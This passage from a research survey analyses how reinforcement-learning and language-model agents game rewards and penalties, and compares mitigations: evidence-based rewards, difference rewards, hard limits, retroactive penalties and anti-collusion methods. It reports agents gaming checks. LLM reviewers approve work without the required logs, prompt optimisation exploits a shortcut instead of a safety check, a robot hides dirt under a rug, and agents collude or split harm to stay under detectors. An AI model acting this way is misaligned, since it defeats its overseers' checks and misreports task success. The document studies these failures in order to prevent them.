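Some of the cases of gaming fit Manheim's categories well. In one of Manheim's models of accidental steering, each agent's effect stays below a threshold, but the sum of the effects exceeds it. The three factory robots match this model when their separate portions of dirty water together overload the pond. Manheim gives false reviews as an example of input spoofing, and false reports against competitors work in much the same way.

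But the categories describe how a failure happens, not whether the agents depend on each other. Manheim's example of accidental steering is overfishing, where each fleet gains from a larger catch whatever the others do. The factory robots belong in the same category, but they can dump all the water without penalty only because they divide it among themselves. Working alone would change a robot's behavior but not a fleet's.

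The classification does not cover successful collusion. Two sellers that collude to keep prices high benefit at their customers' expense, so neither seller has failed in Manheim's sense. Manheim acknowledges that the examples leave out agents that coordinate to manipulate a system.

The list also omits failures in which a system's own outputs help validate it. Manheim thought these failures were especially likely in self-play, where a system's mistakes can reinforce themselves. SPELL's verifier later failed this way when it learned from its own votes.

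## Does a larger or better assigned penalty stop the gaming?

The simplest response to agents that game a penalty is to make it larger. For the two robots in the corridor, any average penalty above 0.2 per trip was enough, because that was all a robot gained by driving fast. When a penalty applies only if something goes wrong, the required size is harder to calculate because it depends on how often that happens, which changes as the agents improve.

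### The price of unchecked work

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this calculation for language models that review each other's work. An agent that accepts its partner's work unchecked earns 1 if the work is right and −(1 + λ) if it is wrong, where λ is an extra penalty for the harm. An agent that rejects the work earns −1 if the work is right and 1 if it is wrong.

Let p be the chance that the work is right. Accepting then earns 2 more than rejecting with probability p, and 2 + λ less with probability 1 − p. The two choices are equally good when

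2p = (2 + λ)(1 − p), or λ = 2p/(1 − p) − 2

| Chance that the work is right | Break-even penalty λ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 87% | about 11 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

As agents improve, they make fewer mistakes to penalize, so the penalty needed to deter unchecked approval grows without limit. Setting λ at 15 deters unchecked approval only until the agents get about 89.5% of their work right.

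A penalty just above the break-even point is also hard to learn from. At p = 0.87 and λ = 12, accepting earns −0.82 on average and rejecting earns −0.74. But a single acceptance earns either 1 or −13, so an agent would need thousands of trials to notice the difference.

When 99% of the work is right, approving it unchecked is sensible if a wrong approval does no more harm than the penalty reflects. In that case, the agents aren't gaming anything. Unchecked approval is a problem if the designer wants the check itself, perhaps because a rare mistake could be far worse than the usual one. That designer shouldn't reward agents for guesses that happen to be right.

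Luo and colleagues therefore make the reward depend on whether an agent has evidence for its verdict. An agent that has received its partner's complete work log earns 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Without the log, it earns 0 for rejecting and −1 for accepting, even if the work turns out to be right. An agent without the log therefore does better by rejecting at any value of p, and there is no penalty weight to set.

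They tested this in a game designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang, in which two agents work together for ten episodes. In each episode, an agent solves its own task, exchanges messages with its partner and gives a verdict on the partner's work. The rules allow it to accept the work only if it has received the complete log. In the main version, the messages hold about 1,000 characters and a log typically has at least 3,000, so the agents should always reject. But after each episode they learn whether their verdicts matched the truth, and the partner's work was right 87% of the time. Agents running an untrained model, Qwen3.6-27B, followed the rule in the first episode. By the sixth, all of them had accepted work without the complete log.

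After training with the evidence reward, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. The agents solved 86.5% of their own tasks, down from 87.0%. Keeping that rate depended on also rewarding them for their own tasks. A version without that reward solved only 80.8% after four rounds of training, compared with 86.7% for the full method. Luo and colleagues did not train agents with a large fixed penalty, so the case against one rests on the calculation.

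Most of the gaming was independent, although the researchers call the unchecked approvals collusion. An agent gets the same reward for accepting whatever its partner does. Untrained agents accepted without checking the log in 72.5% of their verdicts when paired with another untrained agent, and in 69.0% when paired with a trained agent that nearly always rejected.

The evidence reward can also be gamed, because it depends on whether the log arrived, not on whether the agent read it. An agent that accepts every log unread earns 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74 on average. In a version of the game where agents could send complete logs, the published rates imply that trained agents accepted 15 of 28 pieces of wrong work, compared with 18 of 26 before training. Training taught the agents to wait for evidence more than to use it. The agents must also be unable to forge the evidence, so Luo and colleagues suggest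 cryptographically signing the records of what each agent did.

### A penalty with a proven bound

Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, takes a more optimistic view of penalties in multi-agent systems (MAS). The designer defines in advance what counts as a violation, and a detector raises an alarm when violations increase. The system then estimates each agent's share of the responsibility, ρ_i, and subtracts λρ_i from its reward in each of the next H steps. Alqithami's theorem puts an upper limit on the long-run share of steps with a violation:

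η = αH/(λH − g)

Here α is the detector's false-alarm rate and g is the most that misbehaving agents can gain per step. With α = 0.05, H = 25 and g = 1, a penalty of 0.54 should keep violations to 10% of steps. Alqithami's formula for the minimum penalty, (g + αH)/(Hη), gives 0.9, which is more than the bound requires.

The theorem rests on four stated assumptions:

- The system loses at most 20% of its records, at random, and the rest arrive no more than three steps late.
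- Each agent communicates with a limited number of others.
- The agents change their policies more and more slowly.
- Misbehaviour gains at most g per step, and the supervisor can spend more than that.

The most important assumption is that the detector raises an alarm when harm occurs, and the formula has no term for harm the detector misses. If the false-alarm rate α is 0, the formula predicts no violations, but the easiest way for a detector to reach that rate is never to raise an alarm. The detector also ignores increases below a set margin, so agents that increase harm slowly or slightly can avoid the penalty altogether. Escalating penalties, like those for false reports, have the same weakness.

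The proof has a gap too. The theorem requires only that λH exceed g, but the outline of the proof assumes that misbehaviour loses reward during the penalty, which requires λ itself to exceed g. In the example, an agent that gains 1 per step and loses 0.54 to the penalty still has a net gain. Sharing the blame makes this worse because the shares add up to 1, so if ten agents are equally responsible, each receives only a tenth of the penalty.

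Alqithami also describes the penalty as potential-based shaping and argues that it removes undesirable equilibria. These claims conflict, because potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged. The system never cancels the penalty with a later reward, so it is an ordinary penalty.

In simulations, the full system reduced violations in 96% of the settings, typically by about 12%. The reduction came from "policy patching", which overrides an agent's forbidden choices, rather than from the penalty. In a game where 50 agents share a limited resource, the violation rate was 75.4% without the system and 62.6% with it. The rate was 62.7% with only policy patching and 75.4% with only the penalty. The penalty may not have helped because it stays the same whatever the agent does while it lasts, so it can deter only an agent that has learned to predict the next alarm.

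### Paying each agent for its own contribution

A reward or penalty can also fail because it goes to the wrong agent. Suppose three robots can each deliver a parcel, which adds 1 to the team's reward but subtracts 0.5 from the robot's own reward for battery use. If the robots share the team's reward equally, a robot gets only 0.33 for its delivery, less than the 0.5 it loses, so each does better to free-ride by staying idle while the others work. Giving every robot the full team reward removes the incentive to free-ride, because a robot then gets 1 for its delivery. But an idle robot still receives 2 when the others deliver, which makes it hard for the robot to learn that its idleness contributed nothing.

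A difference reward pays each agent for the change it makes to the team's result:

D_i = G − G₋ᵢ

where G is the team's result and G₋ᵢ is what the result would have been without agent i, or with agent i taking some default action. A robot that delivers earns 1 and an idle robot earns 0, whatever the others do.

In *Analysing the Effects of Reward Shaping in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (2017), Mannion, Duggan and Howley proved that difference rewards rank an agent's actions in any given state exactly as the team reward does. Difference rewards subtract the result the team would get without the agent. That result doesn't depend on what the agent does in that state, so subtracting it lowers the value of every action by the same amount.

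This means that a difference reward keeps the flaws of the team reward. Suppose that robots A and B wait together at the handover point from the earlier example, where each gets a bonus of 1.5, while robot C delivers a parcel. Leaving battery costs aside, they earn:

| Robot | Equal share of deliveries | Difference reward for deliveries | Difference reward for deliveries and bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
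| A, waiting | 0.33 | 0 | 3 |
| B, waiting | 0.33 | 0 | 3 |
| C, delivering | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

Difference rewards discourage free-riding but can make joint farming more attractive if the team's result includes the bonuses. If the result counts only deliveries, A and B earn nothing by waiting and would each earn 1 by delivering. If it includes the bonuses, each robot gets credit for both, because removing either robot would eliminate both bonuses. A robot's reward then drops from 3 to 1 if it leaves to make a delivery.

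Penalties based on what each agent adds to a harm work better against agents that divide the harm among themselves. The three factory robots each poured 8 litres of dirty water into a pond that could absorb 12, and each stayed below its own limit. Suppose the designer instead penalizes each robot for the excess it adds. Without one robot, the other two would pour in 16 litres, 4 more than the pond can absorb. The third robot raises the excess from 4 litres to 12, so it is penalized for 8. Each robot gets a reward of 1 per litre it pours, so if the penalty is more than 1 per litre of excess, the robots do best by pouring 12 litres in total. They could still send the water down the storm drain, where it isn't measured.

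Agents may also game the comparison between what the team achieves with them and without them. In a constructed example, robot A can lock a door that B and C need, then open it for them on every trip. B and C deliver two parcels per round with A's help and none without it, so A earns 2. If A leaves the door unlocked and delivers a parcel itself, the team delivers three, but A earns only 1 because B and C would deliver the other two without it. Mannion and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because it compares actions within one state and locking the door changes the states that follow. A designer could prevent this by calculating what the others would have done if A had never been there.

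### What language models do for a share of the reward

Moral hazard is economists' term for taking too little care because others bear the consequences. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested this in a game where each agent chooses among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. An agent can find out which of its partner's options is unsafe and warn the partner, but it loses k by doing so and also gives up a local reward of 0.35.

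In one experiment, scripted partners ensured that the team succeeded only if the tested model paid for the information. Success was worth 1 in total, and the model received a share α of it. Paying was therefore worthwhile for the model when

α > 0.35 + k

An equal share of one half is enough at k = 0.10. It is not enough at k = 0.20, even though the team gains 1 from something that makes the agent lose 0.55.

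Malenfant gave five models 3,015 decisions each at nine values of k. Three of them switched close to the predicted share, with average errors of 0.013 (GPT-5.6 Sol), 0.030 (Claude Opus 4.8) and 0.024 (Nemotron-3 Ultra). Nemotron paid in none of 405 decisions when paying would have left it 0.05 worse off, and in 404 of 405 when paying would have left it 0.05 better off.

Other models helped even when it reduced their own reward. Claude Fable 5 did so in 97.9% of such decisions and Opus 4.8 in 46.3%, although both answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Their explanations sometimes mentioned the loss and gave priority to the partner's safety. A larger share of the reward therefore makes some models help more when they would otherwise help too little, while others need it much less. These models were not learning from the rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether training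 would have made the helpful ones more selfish.

Malenfant also used an automatic method to rewrite the models' instructions to raise their scores in the game. With the new instructions, the team success of another model, Muse Spark 1.1, rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its use of the paid information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In this version of the game, the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one, so the new instructions were to pick the option with the second-highest value. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke this link, and to zero when the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one.

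A larger share of the team's success would not have prevented this, because the shortcut brought the same success without the cost. Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, resembles a difference reward for a single action. It creates versions of each case that look identical but have different unsafe options, then replays them with and without the paid information. Buying the information earns credit only if it improves the result in every version by more than it costs. Models whose instructions were optimised this way kept paying for information when the link changed, though several smaller ones still used the warnings poorly. To use the method, a designer must be able to rerun the same situation many times.

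### Hard limits

A designer can also forbid a behaviour instead of penalising it. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) derives what such a constraint would guarantee for a single cleaning robot. The robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and a sensor counts the cells that look clean. When trained only on the sensor's count, the robot covered two of the four patches of dirt and delivered none to the bin.

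Every patch that disappears from the sensor's view ends up in the bin, under a rug or still on the robot at the end of the episode. The sensor's count of newly clean cells therefore equals the number of deliveries plus the number of patches covered or left on the robot. If a hard limit allows at most K of the latter, then

deliveries ≥ newly clean cells − K

in every episode. With K = 0, the robot can improve the sensor's reading only by delivering dirt.

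Osei used a fixed penalty of 2 for each patch covered or left on the robot, and did not test the hard limit. The trained robot covered nothing and delivered two patches. It had also learned from 20 recorded episodes of genuine cleaning, which made up half of every training batch. In an earlier version, the program overwrote these recordings during training and the robot's deliveries fell back towards zero, so the improvement was not due to the penalty alone.

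The published totals show that the robot picked up a third patch and never delivered it, although Osei describes the final policy as free of both forms of gaming. Discounting may have contributed, because the robot earns 1 as soon as it picks up dirt, while the penalty for keeping it comes at the end of the episode. At the discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that arrives 14 or more steps later counts for less than 1. A hard limit of zero would not have this weakness.

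Alqithami's many-agent simulations include a hard limit, a fixed rule that blocks greedy requests. The rule eliminated violations by design and also produced the highest total reward, 2.60 with 50 agents compared with 2.48 for the full accountability system. When the designer can block an action directly, doing so is better than imposing a penalty that agents weigh against their gains.

Agents can accept a penalty when the harm earns them enough reward. Hard limits prevent this, but they cover only the acts the designer has listed. In a group, the limit also has to apply to the team as a whole, or the members can divide the harm among themselves, as the factory robots did.

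### Penalties that look back

Some harms appear long after the act that caused them. Suppose a robot gains a reward of 10 by opening a valve, and dirty water reaches the pond ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 20 when the water arrives counts for only 20·0.9^10 ≈ 7 when the robot opens the valve, so the robot still gains by opening it. In training, the designer can instead subtract the 20 at the recorded step where the robot opened the valve, so that the full penalty outweighs the reward of 10.

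Idowu and colleagues propose this kind of penalty for collusion but do not test it. The penalty would apply to the recent steps that contributed to the collusion. It would help most against agents that postpone a harm, such as households that delay their electricity use until a payment period ends.

The length of the window is hard to choose. A window covering only the last five steps misses the robot with the valve. Alqithami's system looks back 25 steps to assign responsibility, but in simulations where some agents turned hostile, half the alarms came more than 71 steps after the attack began. The system could still catch agents that continued to misbehave, but a short burst might be over before the window started. A longer window includes more innocent actions. Three robots take 75 actions in 25 steps, and penalising all of them would discourage useful work. Idowu and colleagues also note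 that the owner of a penalised agent could change it slightly and redeploy it under a new name, which would clear its record.

### Removing the threat of retaliation

Sellers may learn to keep prices high because each expects the other to retaliate against a price cut. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* therefore tests a method called CURB, which includes a penalty for retaliation. For each price, CURB compares how likely a seller is to choose it after being undercut by its rival and how likely it is to choose it otherwise. The penalty is λ times half the sum of the absolute differences. For example, if a seller picks the lower of two prices 80% of the time after a cut and 10% of the time otherwise, half the sum is 0.7. At λ = 0.2, the seller loses 0.14 per period, about 40% of the monopoly profit of 0.34.

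The researchers prove that a large enough penalty removes every stable outcome that depends on threats between two sellers. But two sellers that both charge the monopoly price whatever happens never incur the penalty, and they would also avoid one tied to the market average. CURB therefore also adds invented experiences to the training data, in which a seller cuts its price and its rival doesn't respond. From these, each seller learns that undercutting is profitable.

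In Calvano and colleagues' market, combining the penalty with the invented experiences reduced the average collusion score from 0.88 to about 0.003 at λ = 0.2, but had almost no effect at λ = 0.05. The penalty alone removed only part of the collusion, and the invented experiences alone removed very little. This suggests that both sides of the dispute over these sellers are partly right, because retaliation and the sellers' failure to discover that a price cut would be profitable both help to keep prices high.

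With three sellers, λ = 0.2 reduced collusion only partly and λ = 0.5 almost eliminated it. The proof does not cover this case.

CURB is aimed at agents that depend on each other through threats. It doesn't address a farming loop in which each agent only needs a partner. It could also do damage where retaliation is useful, as when agents in a fishery report those that overfish. The designer has to decide in advance which reactions are harmful, which can be difficult even in a market, because a seller that cuts its price after a rival does may just be competing.

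### Learners that cannot collude

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, restrict the learning method instead of changing the reward. They call an action dominated if another action has earned more in nearly every period so far. A domination-avoiding learner almost never chooses such an action. Several standard methods have this property, including multiplicative weights, which gradually shifts probability towards actions that would have earned more.

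A simplified version of Calvano and colleagues' market, with only three prices, shows how this rules out collusion. The table gives a seller's profit for each combination:

| Own price | Rival charges 1.47 | Rival charges 1.66 | Rival charges 1.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 0.222 | 0.296 | 0.366 |
| 1.66 | 0.194 | 0.292 | 0.410 |
| 1.92 | 0.118 | 0.202 | 0.337 |

A seller earns more at 1.66 than at 1.92 whatever its rival charges, so both sellers stop charging 1.92. While a rival still charges 1.92, a seller earns the most at 1.66. Once neither charges 1.92, a seller always earns more at 1.47 than at 1.66, so both end up at 1.47, the competitive price.

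Nisan and Zerah prove that this happens with any finite set of prices that covers the competitive price. If neighbouring prices are at most ε apart, two domination-avoiding sellers eventually spend almost all their time within 2ε of the competitive price. A weaker and more familiar guarantee, low external regret, means that a learner does nearly as well over time as the best single action would have done. They also show that some learners with this guarantee can still collude.

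Q-learning falls outside the theorem because it takes future rewards into account, so a seller using it may keep charging a price that looks dominated in any single period. A domination-avoiding learner can't give up immediate reward for later reward in this way. Nisan and Zerah regard the exclusion of such learners as the main limitation of their result and expect it not to hold for sufficiently clever agents. Short-sightedness would also be a serious handicap in most tasks that use shaping, where an agent has to, for example, clean a river or cross a football pitch before it earns anything.

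The guarantee also does not cover other kinds of gaming. At the handover point, each robot's better choice depends on what the other robot does, so neither action is dominated. Two robots that avoid dominated actions could still learn to both wait and deliver nothing.
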